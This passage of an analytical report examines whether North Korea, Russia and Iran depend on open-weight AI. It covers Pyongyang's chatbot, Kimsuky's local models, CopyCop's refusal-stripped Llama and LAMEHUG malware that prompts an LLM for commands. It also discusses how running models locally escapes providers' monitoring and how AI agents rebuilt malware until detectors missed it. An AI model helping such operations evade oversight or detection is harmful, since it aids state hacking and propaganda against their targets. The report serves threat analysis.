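The most common error with this material is to assume that the state can already do what a paper studies. Ri also co-wrote a 2022 paper on a "battle game" that used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program earned rewards for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy, and for how long it survived.

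38 North infers that the authors had real artillery combat in mind, and notes that they cited a Chinese military researcher's work on simulating air combat. But the authors didn't explain what the program controlled or what its simulated battlefield looked like. It could be an early planning tool for the army or little more than a computer game, so a headline that North Korea "uses AI for wargaming" would claim much more than the paper shows.

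Research on number-plate recognition has better support. Daily NK, a Seoul-based outlet with sources inside North Korea, described a system that researchers had built to run on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, to suit the country's computers. In January 2020 it had separately reported that military headquarters in Pyongyang had automated gates that could detect unregistered or fake plates from 20 metres away. The gates might run different software, and the report relies on an unnamed source. Still, a paper and an independent sighting of a matching system are much stronger evidence than a paper alone.

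### State media and friendly interviews

State media exaggerate the quality of North Korean systems. In 2019 a propaganda outlet announced that Dambo, a face-recognition system from Kim Il Sung University, was "faster and more accurate than other products" (UPI, 2019), a claim that means little without a named rival and an error rate. Official statistics tend to obscure the programme's scale. The government planned to increase science spending by 9.5 per cent in 2024 and 9 per cent in 2025, according to Yoon, but it publishes only the growth rates, never the amounts.

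Official rhetoric is also a poor guide to what the state is building. In June 2026, NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* concluded from recent speeches and articles that Pyongyang saw AI mainly as a tool for national development. Five months later, state television showed a chatbot that looked much like ChatGPT.

State media's images can be as hard to interpret as its text. In February 2025 the state broadcaster Voice of Korea showed researchers at Kim Il Sung University's AI institute studying ChatGPT. The Asia Business Daily's *"DeepSeek Success Is a Defeat for the US," Says North Korea* described the material on view as a document about essay writing with GPT-4, while Jung (2025), in *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*, described it as a program. Researchers could read a document about ChatGPT without having access to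 ChatGPT itself, and The Korea Times (2025) said it was unclear whether they had access.

Park Min-ju, a South Korean professor, told a conference that North Korean universities were using ChatGPT and that the state was "highly likely" to be training hackers with it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say*. The second claim is an inference. Even if both claims are right, they aren't evidence that North Korea uses open-weight models, because ChatGPT is a closed service.

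The Choson Sinbo, a pro-Pyongyang newspaper in Japan, praised DeepSeek that month for matching ChatGPT without the most advanced chips. It argued that open-source development cuts costs and speeds up innovation, and that "technological superiority cannot be maintained through sanctions and blockades", in The Asia Business Daily's translation. This shows that North Korea's supporters abroad had noticed why open models are useful to a country under sanctions, but it isn't evidence that anyone in Pyongyang had installed one.

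Interviews in such outlets can be more informative, particularly when officials admit problems. Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the university's AI institute, told another pro-Pyongyang outlet in Japan that North Korea was sending "exchange students, interns and researchers to countries including Russia". Kim conceded that sanctions made this difficult, The Moscow Times reported, citing NK News. The admission is credible, though an official whose programme is behind also has a reason to blame sanctions. He did not say how many people had gone or what they were studying.

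The treaty that Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024 gives the exchanges a formal basis and names AI as a field for joint research. A former South Korean diplomat who had worked in Moscow told NK News that Russia could hardly supply advanced chips, since it imports its own. Russia's skills may be more valuable to North Korea than any chips it could send. A North Korean who worked with a Russian team that adapts Qwen could learn the method and take the weights home on a portable drive. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

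### Is there a North Korean language model?

The early signs were indirect. In January 2024 the Pyongyang journal *Computer and Program Technology* published an in-depth paper on generative AI, which foreign experts took as a sign that good researchers were working on the subject. Later that year, an official at South Korea's National Intelligence Service cited "trends indicating efforts to develop their own generative AI", according to NK Insider. The official didn't describe a finished model or say what the efforts involved. A programmer who graduated from Kim Chaek University and later defected thought the country had the talent but would struggle with hardware, internet access and foreign contacts.

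The domestic journals suggest that much of the work was still behind the field a year later. Yoon's list for early 2025 includes a question-answering system built on an LSTM, a type of network that most language-model developers had abandoned by about 2019. Another paper used reinforcement learning to improve a chatbot.

The strongest evidence of pretraining dates from June 2026. Researchers at the State Academy of Sciences reported that they had made a scaled-down version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, trained it on Korean text and built it into a handwriting recogniser, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026). In such a system, the language model typically helps choose between similar-looking characters by scoring how well each one fits the sentence.

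The researchers probably trained this model from random weights. OpenAI trained its weights on mostly English text, and they wouldn't fit a smaller network unless someone cut them down. Training from scratch would also have been easy. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so training a model of that size on a billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^17 operations. A single 2018 gaming card running at 20 trillion useful operations per second could finish in about ten hours. North Korea can therefore pretrain a language model, but one of this size can't hold a useful conversation.

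On November 17, 2026, the educational channel Ryongnamsan TV showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom. *북한, AI 챗봇 ‘지혜의 샘’ 공개…“사회·정치 질문 말라”* (Lim, 2026) reports that it takes questions in Korean and English and can translate. Researchers at Kim Il Sung University developed it with a Pyongyang software company and displayed it at a national IT exhibition, according to *North Korea unveils ‘Fountain of Wisdom’ AI chatbot with strict limits* (The News International, 2026). An on-screen notice limits users to questions about science and technology and forbids political or "uncultured" ones. *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot, and We Are Terrified* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a further warning that users are responsible for any consequences of malicious use.

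North Korea calls the technology "our style" of generative AI. Morales (2026), in *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*, uses the phrase "homegrown LLM" (large language model) in the headline. But "our style" could equally describe a foreign model with North Korean fine-tuning and rules. INSS judged in a brief of November 26 that the developers had most likely modified a model published by a foreign company, according to Park (2026), in *INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"*.

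As part of the reasoning, Kim Min-jung, who directs the institute's technology centre, told Radio Free Asia that a few older chips are enough to adapt Llama, Gemma or Qwen but not to train a large model from scratch. This argument depends on how good the chatbot is. A hundred 2018 gaming cards, if they could work together without delays, would need only about ten days to match the training of ibnsina-3b, the small Persian model whose developer advises against using it for factual questions. North Korea could have trained Fountain of Wisdom alone if the chatbot is equally bad at science, but foreign weights are a much more likely explanation if it answers well in two languages.

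Another small clue is that the chatbot's filter checks whether a question seeks forbidden knowledge before the model generates an answer. Developers would especially need this if the model had learned from foreign websites that discuss the Kim family freely, though they might add it to any chatbot as a precaution. 38 North also points out that North Korean teams have a record of reusing open-source projects with few changes.

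Nobody outside the country has published a test of the chatbot, and Radio Free Asia notes that little is known about its training data or accuracy. A visitor who sent it a few hundred prompts and recorded the answers might be able to show whether they match Qwen's or Llama's unusually often. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to say the chatbot probably runs on adapted open weights, but not to name the model.

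Even if INSS is right, North Korea may not depend on open weights for this purpose. According to Yoon, the state has been building a network to distribute scientific literature since 2016, and factories, farms and other institutions across the country joined it in 2018. An engineer who lost access to the chatbot could still look up the answer there, though more slowly.

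## Reading reports on hacking and propaganda without counting only what is visible

Hackers and propagandists leave traces abroad, on rented servers, on victims' computers and in accounts with foreign companies. These traces can show what an operator has run, which North Korean papers and broadcasts seldom do. But outsiders find some kinds of AI use far more easily than others, so the published cases are a skewed sample. The best-documented cases of open-weight model use involve the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky, the Russian propaganda network CopyCop and the malware LAMEHUG.

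### Kimsuky's local models

The hacking group Kimsuky works for North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau and has spent years sending malicious files to diplomats, researchers and security specialists. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians published findings from months of analysing the group's command-and-control servers, which hackers use to direct infected computers. Kimsuky had also used these servers to develop malware, manage stolen data and experiment with AI.

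Genians found three programs for running models locally: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. The evidence goes beyond downloads. The server held the pair of key files that Ollama creates when it is first started. GPT4All's folder held a database for a feature that searches the user's documents and passes relevant passages to the model. Msty is more ambiguous because it can also connect to closed services such as ChatGPT and Claude, but Genians found its component for running models locally.

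The group had also saved Whisper, an open-weight speech-recognition model from OpenAI, and a Korean guide to transcribing recordings. Other files included components for building local models into the group's own programs and others for calling OpenAI's paid services.

Genians found no large training datasets or fine-tuned models, and concluded that Kimsuky was still learning how to build existing AI into its attacks. The company didn't name any language model that the group had run or establish which documents were in the database, though stolen files are the obvious guess. Genians warns that such a database could help the hackers find valuable material in a large collection of stolen files, but it did not observe them doing so.

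Genians attributes the servers to Kimsuky because the techniques match the group's earlier campaigns and the operators used North Korean spellings, even after correcting their typing. Somebody almost certainly installed and started these programs, and it was very likely Kimsuky. It is unknown whether a local model has contributed to an attack.

The same logs recorded the use of closed services. An operator wrote a technical question in Korean, translated it into English with Google Translate and pasted it into ChatGPT. The group also used Cursor, an AI coding tool. The Genians findings therefore don't prove that Kimsuky has moved to open models.

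### CopyCop's Llama models

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, runs fake news websites that attack Ukraine and the Western leaders who support it. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 sites that the network set up between January and September of that year. The company judged that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates the new sites with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

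Recorded Future considers it "very likely" that CopyCop uses models on its own servers, and the evidence seems to support that. A website linked to Dougan had a login page for Open WebUI, a program that gives self-hosted models a chat window. In a French television interview, he showed a script that called Ollama, one of the programs on Kimsuky's server. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased against Russia, mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama, and admitted asking the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on. The US Treasury and The Washington Post had already reported that the GRU was paying for his AI servers.

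The identity of the model is less certain, and the evidence supports only that it is probably a modified Llama 3 8B. One article on a CopyCop site contained model-generated text giving the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Models often get this date wrong, but it is close to March 2023, the date Meta gives for Llama 3 8B. Recorded Future then looked for the most popular versions of that model without the original's refusals, and found two. In its summary, Recorded Future says CopyCop is likely using both, but in the technical section it suggests only that CopyCop is potentially using one of them.

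Some CopyCop articles went online with the model's comments still in them, including a request for clearer instructions. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's refusals can make it follow instructions less consistently, which makes such mistakes more likely. A leading closed model would probably make fewer of them, but its provider could read the requests and ban the account.

### LAMEHUG's hosted model

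Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team discovered the LAMEHUG malware in July 2025, in phishing emails to Ukrainian officials. Once on a Windows computer, it prompted a language model to write commands for collecting documents and system information. It then ran the commands and sent the results to its operators. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, describes it as the first known malware to build a language model directly into an attack.

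The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba. LAMEHUG sent its requests to Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models and offers access to them through an API. The malware did not contain the model or call a copy on a Russian server. Although the weights were open, Hugging Face could log the requests and cut off the account, as with any hosted service.

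The Ukrainian team attributed LAMEHUG with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that belongs to the GRU. MITRE's entry also names APT28 but gives no confidence level, so a writer who relies only on the entry could report a qualified judgement as fact. Google supports the attribution, having identified APT28 using the same malware in June 2025. Google calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, so a careless reader could count one program as two.

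### Documented use of closed models

Many more public cases involve closed models. APT42, a hacking group that probably belongs to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, has used Google's Gemini to write and debug its tools and to invent personas to win targets' trust, according to Google findings that Recorded Future reviewed in July 2026. Ynetnews' *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations* reports that by September the group was also using language models to help build attack infrastructure. Iranian propagandists, meanwhile, were asking models for detailed prompts for image generators, which then produced photorealistic pictures of people who don't exist.

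ChatGPT appears in the Iranian cases too. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked hacking persona, had used it to research industrial control equipment. In April 2026 a newer persona, Ababil of Minab, reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script for an attack that deleted databases at an American vehicle-tracking service. Recorded Future thinks Ababil of Minab is probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry.

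North Korean operators have used closed models for hacking and for getting jobs. CyberScoop reports that one group consulted Gemini "multiple days a week" for technical support, and another used it to gather information on jobs and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies. The job research fits a long-running scheme in which North Koreans take remote IT work under false identities and send the money home. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how these workers used its model, Claude. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes the company's finding that people who couldn't write basic code or professional English were now passing technical interviews. Before that, the regime spent years training workers for these jobs.

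OpenAI has been more careful about attribution. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes how the company banned accounts that prepared fraudulent job applications. The behaviour matched North Korean schemes, but OpenAI could not determine the users' nationality. In another case, OpenAI banned Korean-speaking users who were developing malware, and again said it could not independently attribute the activity. That activity overlapped with attacks that used the code-sharing site GitHub to target South Korean diplomatic missions. Kimsuky also attacks diplomatic missions and uses GitHub, so this case and the Genians case may involve the same people.

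Russian operators have used closed models for some of the most advanced work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an espionage group whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole material from drone manufacturers. It used Claude at every stage, and when security products detected its malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. A separate Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station.

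In a third group of cases, nobody has identified the model. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that the North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to study software vulnerabilities, but did not name the model. Recorded Future lists several pieces of Iranian malware whose code contained emojis or other signs of AI authorship. Gemini is a reasonable guess for one of them, because the Iranian group MuddyWater had experimented with it, but a local copy of Qwen could also have produced code with emojis. These cases belong in a separate "unknown" column, because the evidence doesn't support adding them to the closed-model total.

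In November 2026 Google described what it believes to be the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. The system linked several AI agents, which used both frontier models and locally hosted ones (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but it did not name a group or a government. The attackers may be criminals, and they may not live in Russia, so the attack is not yet evidence about the Russian state.

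### Why closed models dominate the reports

When someone uses a closed model to build malware, the provider may notice, ban the user and publish a report. No provider sees requests to a local model, so outsiders learn about local use only when something goes wrong, such as when hackers leave a server exposed or a propagandist displays a script on television.

In July 2026, Microsoft reported on a Midnight Blizzard method that involved stealing data from people who used hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic could then describe the AI workflows behind the group's operations because the requests had gone through Claude. If the hackers had used a local model, investigators could still have found the victims and the malware, but might never have learned how much of the work AI had done.

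Providers miss a lot even on their own services. Anthropic first identified the radio operation after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic also can't follow an influence operation's material once it leaves Claude, so it relies on outside research to find out who saw it. OpenAI has a similar problem when people use several models. In October 2025, it described a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warns that people may use different models at different stages of an operation.

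Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are among the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. They help show what skilled attackers can do, but percentages calculated from them would mean little. Anthropic's broader statistics cover only people who used Claude. In one of its studies, the share of medium- or high-risk actors rose from 33 per cent to 56 per cent in under a year. That rise could reflect more dangerous use of AI everywhere, but the study would not count any cautious group that had moved to its own hardware.

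Running a model locally removes the AI companies' view "entirely", as cyberwarrior76's pseudonymous newsletter *THE OFFLINE TURN* argues, but others can still find evidence of its use, as Genians showed. Local models can also leave traces on a victim's computers. Ynetnews reports that a Chinese espionage group installed open models in the cloud accounts of organisations it had broken into, which gave it free computing power and avoided some of the monitoring on commercial APIs. Google could report this because the models were running in the victims' accounts, not on the group's own computers.

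### An example with numbers

Suppose a country's hackers and propagandists use AI in 1,000 operations a year, 900 with local models and 100 with closed ones. Providers detect and publish 30 per cent of the closed-model operations, or 30 cases. Researchers find an exposed server in 1 per cent of the local operations, or nine cases. The public therefore reads about 39 operations, 77 per cent of which involve closed models, even though 90 per cent of all the operations used local ones.

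Someone who knew how much outsiders find could correct for this:

actual operations ≈ published cases ÷ share of operations that outsiders find

Dividing the 30 closed-model cases by 0.30 gives 100 operations, and dividing the nine local cases by 0.01 gives 900. Nobody knows the real shares, and the answer is very sensitive to them. The table shows the results of different guesses for the same 39 published cases.

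| Share of closed use found | Share of local use found | Implied closed operations | Implied local operations | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 100 | 30 | 23% |
| 30% | 5% | 100 | 180 | 64% |
| 30% | 1% | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| 3% | 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 47% |

Taking the published cases at face value means assuming, as in the first row, that a secret server is as easy to find as a ChatGPT account, which is very unlikely. But the third row can't be taken as the true figure for North Korea or Iran either, because closed-model use can also stay hidden, for example behind accounts in other people's names. As the last row shows, this quickly brings the local share back down. A small number of known local cases is compatible with a large hidden programme, but doesn't show that one exists.

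The calculation also assumes that each operation uses only one kind of model. Kimsuky used both local models and closed services, so an analyst would do better to record separately whether each group uses each kind. The percentages could then total more than 100.

The same finding can also be counted more than once. Security companies name hacking groups independently, so APT42 is also called Charming Kitten, Mint Sandstorm, GreenBravo and, at Google, CALANQUE ION. Recorded Future's review of Iranian operations draws heavily on cases that Google and OpenAI had already published. Five articles about APT42 and Gemini may describe a single finding, while far fewer writers have repeated the Genians report.

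Better figures would come from servers that investigators found for reasons unrelated to AI. Genians was tracking malware when it found Kimsuky's models, so its method could detect both local programs and ChatGPT use. If investigators examined 20 such servers and found local models on 12 and signs of closed services on 15, those numbers would be a much better measure of the group's habits than any count of banned accounts, though they would still miss models on machines that never connected to the internet. The one group of servers Genians found is too small a sample for any percentage, but it is enough to show that North Korean hackers don't use only closed models.

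### Did the operations depend on open weights?

Use is only the first of the three tests for dependence. The other two are whether the country could build an equally capable model and whether it has a good substitute.

CopyCop fails the second test because Llama was a convenience for this kind of work. Llama 3 8B is a small model that fits on a single gaming card if its parameters are compressed. By the training formula, repeating Meta's run of 15 trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, or three weeks on 1,000 H100s. Sber has done much larger runs, and Yandex has its own 8-billion-parameter model. A Russian model might also suit Dougan's politics better, although the early GigaChat models were poor at following instructions, which was already CopyCop's weak point.

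The generated articles were also only part of the operation. Of the 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future examined, 29 only republished rewritten news. Their main purpose was to make the network look like real media until its operators needed somewhere to post a fabricated story. CopyCop reached the most people through those fabrications, many of them deepfakes or staged interviews, and through the influencers who spread them. If CopyCop lost Llama, its websites would have fewer articles, but it could still invent scandals and have influencers spread them.

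The model in LAMEHUG would be even easier to replace. It wrote short commands for collecting files, which malware authors have long written themselves and put directly into their programs. Generating the commands during the attack may make the malware harder to recognise, but the attack then fails if Hugging Face blocks the account or the victim's network blocks Hugging Face. Google called this kind of malware "nascent" in 2025, and APT28 did not need it to steal documents.

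Kimsuky comes closer to dependence. A hundred of the 2018 gaming cards that South Korean researchers have linked to North Korea would need about 11 years to match the training of Llama 3 8B, even if they could work together without delays. North Korea therefore passes the second test for any local model of that quality. The third test is harder to judge. ChatGPT could summarise stolen documents better than a small local model, but Kimsuky would have to show them to an American company. Ordinary search software would keep the documents private, but it could only find keywords, not answer questions. If the group comes to rely on its document database, it will depend on open weights, but according to Genians it was still learning how to use the tools.

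Recorded Future concluded that AI made Iranian hacking faster in 2026 but did not change its nature. The groups still relied on phishing, stolen passwords and malware that wipes computers, all of which they used before language models existed. In one campaign against Iranian activists, the security company HarfangLab found many signs of AI in the malware but thought AI "could not compensate" for the developers' hasty work and shallow technical understanding. Without AI of any kind, the sponsors of these operations would lose time, but probably not the ability to carry them out.

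AI has helped Iran most with propaganda. One group that makes animated videos for the regime can produce two minutes of film in about 24 hours, a pace that would be hard to keep up by hand. Iranian diplomatic accounts that posted AI-generated memes drew nearly a billion views in 50 days, though that figure covers all their posts, not only the memes. This work depends mainly on image, video and voice generators, and Recorded Future doesn't establish that they were open models. It is therefore evidence that Iranian propaganda relies on AI, but not that it relies on open-weight models.

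The North Korean IT workers may need AI more than anyone else in these cases, since some of them apparently can't do their jobs without it. Reports document their use of Claude, a closed model. Open weights would become important to them if providers got much better at finding and shutting down their accounts, because a good open coding model could then keep many of them employed.

Small models can do most of the documented tasks, such as translating, rewriting news and debugging short programs. An article in Lawfare argues that they can now do ordinary hacking too. It describes an attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and suggests that the same person could now automate as much with Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. If so, open models can replace closed ones for a growing range of attacks, and the lack of reported cases is even less reassuring.

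The most ambitious operations, such as rebuilding malware every time a security product detects it or searching for new vulnerabilities around the clock, require a model that can work for hours without losing track of the task. Russia might manage some of this with GigaChat 4, which did better than DeepSeek 4.1 on a test of command-line work. North Korea and Iran have no comparable model of their own. They can use closed models until a provider notices them, or run the best open model their hardware can support. They are therefore more likely to become dependent on open weights for automated hacking than for any other covert use, although no published case yet shows either country running an automated hacking system on a local model.

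## Checking whether weapons and surveillance systems need large open models

Drones that choose their own targets and cameras that recognise faces are the most visible uses of AI by the Russian, Iranian and North Korean states. They are poor evidence of whether these states depend on open-weight language models, because they mostly use small vision models that a sanctioned country can train itself. Military headquarters have only recently begun using language models, and the best evidence of this comes from Russia.

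### Why drones use small vision models

A strike drone must locate a vehicle in its camera image to steer towards it. An object detector returns a list of boxes for each video frame, each box with a position, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. It can process dozens of frames a second. A language model writes text one token at a time, which is too slow for steering.

A drone's computer also has to be on board. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that jamming rules out remote servers and that a drone has little room or power to spare. The object detector YOLOv5, which Ultralytics released in 2020, fits easily. One of its smaller versions has 7.2 million parameters, which take up about 14 megabytes at two bytes each. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up almost 10,000 times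 as much.

Training such a detector is cheap too. Processing one picture takes about 16.5 billion operations, and training on it takes roughly three times as many. The standard training set has 118,000 pictures, and developers typically go through it 300 times:

118,000 × 300 × 3 × 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10^18 operations

That is less than it takes to train the image-recognition model ResNet-50. One of North Korea's old gaming cards could train ResNet-50 in under two days, so all three countries could manage it.

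Open release still saves developers work, because they can download the detector's code, weights already trained on everyday pictures, and labelled datasets. Root-Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* describes a beginner who built a target-recognition program in 48 hours with free tools. But the standard dataset has labels for people, cars and trucks, not tanks or howitzers, so military developers have to collect and label their own battlefield footage.

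Russia has plenty of footage of drone strikes. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov ordered a database of the strikes in mid-2025, and the military uses the recordings to train AI models, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. Russian defence companies can also use Platform-GNS, a state research centre's free toolkit for building image-recognition networks.

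Some AI guidance may not need downloaded weights. On the Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone, the operator locks onto a target and the software follows a moving, high-contrast patch of the picture without identifying it. Programmers were writing trackers like this before modern neural networks. CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the more sophisticated Lancet.

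### What investigators found in the V2U

The V2U is a Russian drone that carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and can search for targets by itself. Ukraine's military intelligence service published a description of the drone's parts in June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the service on the drone's computer. Two other Ukrainian outlets, United24 Media and Militarnyi (*Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*), describe other parts.

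| Part | Maker or origin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI computer | Nvidia Jetson Orin, United States | Hubina |
| Board that holds it | Leetop, China | Hubina (model A203); CSIS (model A603) |
| Camera sensor | Sony, Japan | United24 Media |
| Relay | TE Connectivity, Ireland | United24 Media |
| Motor, GPS module, rangefinder, storage drive | Chinese makers | United24 Media |
| Modem in early versions | Microdrive, used with a Ukrainian SIM card | Militarnyi |
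| Vision software | YOLOv5 | CSIS |

The two board names may refer to different batches, or one may be a mistake. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the Jetson module's price as $249, which fits only the cheapest kit in the Jetson Orin range. Nvidia sells these kits to students and hobbyists, which makes them hard to keep out of Russia.

The evidence for the hardware comes mainly from one side in the war, and TechRadar notes that nobody else has confirmed that the V2U is an AI weapon. The evidence for the software is weaker. CSIS says only that the drone "reportedly" runs YOLOv5, and adds that the drone recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion instead of classifying them. That is odd, because YOLOv5 labels every object it finds. The V2U may combine a detector with a simpler tracker, or CSIS's description may be imprecise.

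The case for full autonomy became stronger over time. V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, so an operator could take control, but those recovered in October and November had none. CSIS also describes an incident that May in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. This is weaker evidence of autonomy, because V2Us recovered a month later still had modems, so a person could have been directing the seven drones.

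Russian engineers could train another detector to replace YOLOv5, but without the Jetson they would need a slower, heavier or more power-hungry computer. CSIS counted 705 parts relevant to AI in recovered Russian drones, and American companies had made about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. The count includes any processor that could in theory support AI, so it doesn't show that each one ran a neural network. CSIS also classified parts by the location of the maker's headquarters, and many American parts reach Russia through China.

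Sokolov reports in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that even the Russian-made Delta Sprut XL computer depends on smuggled AI chips.

### Iranian and North Korean claims about AI weapons

The best evidence of AI in an Iranian-designed drone comes from Ukraine. Recorded Future reports that in June 2025, Ukrainian forces brought down an upgraded Shahed carrying a Jetson Orin and a thermal camera. But Russia had launched it, so it doesn't show what Iran's own forces use.

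Recorded Future found no public report of AI components in any drone that Iran launched between February 28 and June 1, 2026. Iran claimed to have hit Israel's Ben Gurion Airport on March 21 with the Arash-2, a drone it had advertised as navigating with AI. Israeli and American sources have not confirmed the strike or that the drone uses AI.

Iranian commanders had also promoted several missiles as AI-enhanced before the war, but their wartime statements emphasised hypersonic speed and mass salvos. This counts slightly against the earlier claims, since the commanders had a propaganda motive to mention AI, though they may have wanted to keep any use of it secret. Farzin Nadimi, an expert on Iran's military, told the Financial Times that the Revolutionary Guards should be capable of using such technology but it was unclear whether they had done so in combat.

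Russia probably sent drones or parts to Iran in 2026, but it is uncertain whether any used AI. Unconfirmed pictures of wreckage near Dubai show the marking of a Russian factory in Izhevsk. An American official said only that Russia "might be" supplying versions with AI. The Economist described a Russian proposal to give Iran "unjammable" drones, but these relied on fibre-optic cables and satellite links, which let a human operator keep control and don't require AI.

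North Korea's state news agency reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of AI-equipped suicide drones. Outsiders have no wreckage to examine, and a photograph of a drone hitting its target can't show whether software or a person steered it. 38 North describes some of the country's work on autonomous weapons as early-stage. Besides target-detection software, North Korea would need a suitable onboard computer.

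### Face recognition in Russia and Iran

A face-recognition network turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists, so the software identifies someone by finding the closest match in a database. At four bytes per number, the lists for 500 million faces take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

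The Russian company NtechLab advertises that its FindFace software can search a database of that size in less than a second. This is a marketing claim, but Biometric Update reports that the company has ranked among the leaders in accuracy tests by NIST, the US standards institute.

*Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) uses leaked contracts to trace how FindFace reached Iran. NtechLab licensed it to an Iranian start-up in August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out. Kama, a company whose head belongs to the Revolutionary Guards, later took over the business. One 2021 contract covered real-time identification from 200 cameras for about €180,000. An internal Kama document confirmed that two security agencies used the software.

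It is less certain that the authorities used FindFace against protesters in January 2026. Cybersecurity researcher Nima Fatemi told the journalists that all the evidence pointed that way, but he also said "I assume that it was operational". Recorded Future calls its use "very likely", which is reasonable, but it cites the same investigation and so adds no independent evidence.

Iran bought FindFace, a commercial product made by the Russian company NtechLab, so its use may show dependence on Russia but doesn't show dependence on open weights. An Iranian source familiar with the industry said domestic alternatives were worse at recognising moving faces in live video. The contracts set no time limit on the licences, so Iran could probably keep using its existing copies if NtechLab stopped selling to it, though it might lose updates.

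Russia's camera network is less advanced than official statements suggest. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, only about 7 per cent of the country's 15 million cameras were connected to AI in May 2026, though that is still about a million.

### Language models in military headquarters

In July 2026, Russia's Defence Ministry confirmed that its command bodies had a recommendation system based on a large language model, according to Amoussou's *Face à l'Ukraine, la Russie mise sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Kommersant's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026), citing Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin, reports that more than 2,000 people in 35 central command bodies had access by late November. That averages about 60 people per body, in armed forces with more than a million soldiers. These official claims about access don't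 show how often people use the system or how well it works.

The announcement came sooner than earlier Russian assessments suggested. According to CSIS, those assessments rated the military's image analysis at 6 to 9 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, but its text analysis at only 1 to 3. Either progress was quick or the ministry is describing a trial as a working system. The military does have a use for text analysis, because commanders and their staff spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time on documents.

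It is unclear which model the ministry's system was built on. CSIS's summary says Russian developers "actively adapt" Mistral, Qwen and Llama for military use, but the body of the study says only that the military will probably do so. Its main evidence is civilian job advertisements, which show that start-ups often choose foreign open models while large organisations tend to use GigaChat or YandexGPT. CSIS found no public evidence of formal partnerships between the ministry and major Russian technology companies. The ministry could still have used GigaChat without a partnership, since Sber publishes the weights of its recent models.

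A downloaded model is also only one part of a working system. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, hired the Kazan company Mikord to build a media-monitoring system called Pauk ("spider"). The Insider reports that the project stalled because Mikord couldn't build a stable service linking an external network, a closed FSB network and complex language models. Access to open weights would not have solved the problem of connecting these parts.

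For Iran, the military journal articles that the Financial Times reviewed are evidence of research interest, not deployment. They included studies of electromagnetic warfare, faster decisions in command centres, drone guidance and underwater targeting, and much of this work would not require a language model. Nicole Grajewski, another expert on Iran's military, thought the consistent targeting in Iran's opening strikes across the Gulf might indicate that AI had helped plan them, but careful human planning could have produced the same pattern.

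The clearest Iranian examples involve closed services. Google found that the hacking group APT42 used Gemini to study how to jam American F-35 fighter jets. Nadimi said that Google Translate had helped Iran's security establishment study Western military research much faster.

There is no comparable public evidence that North Korea's army uses language models for planning. The closest case is Kimsuky's experiments with local models.

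### Which uses need open weights and which need chips

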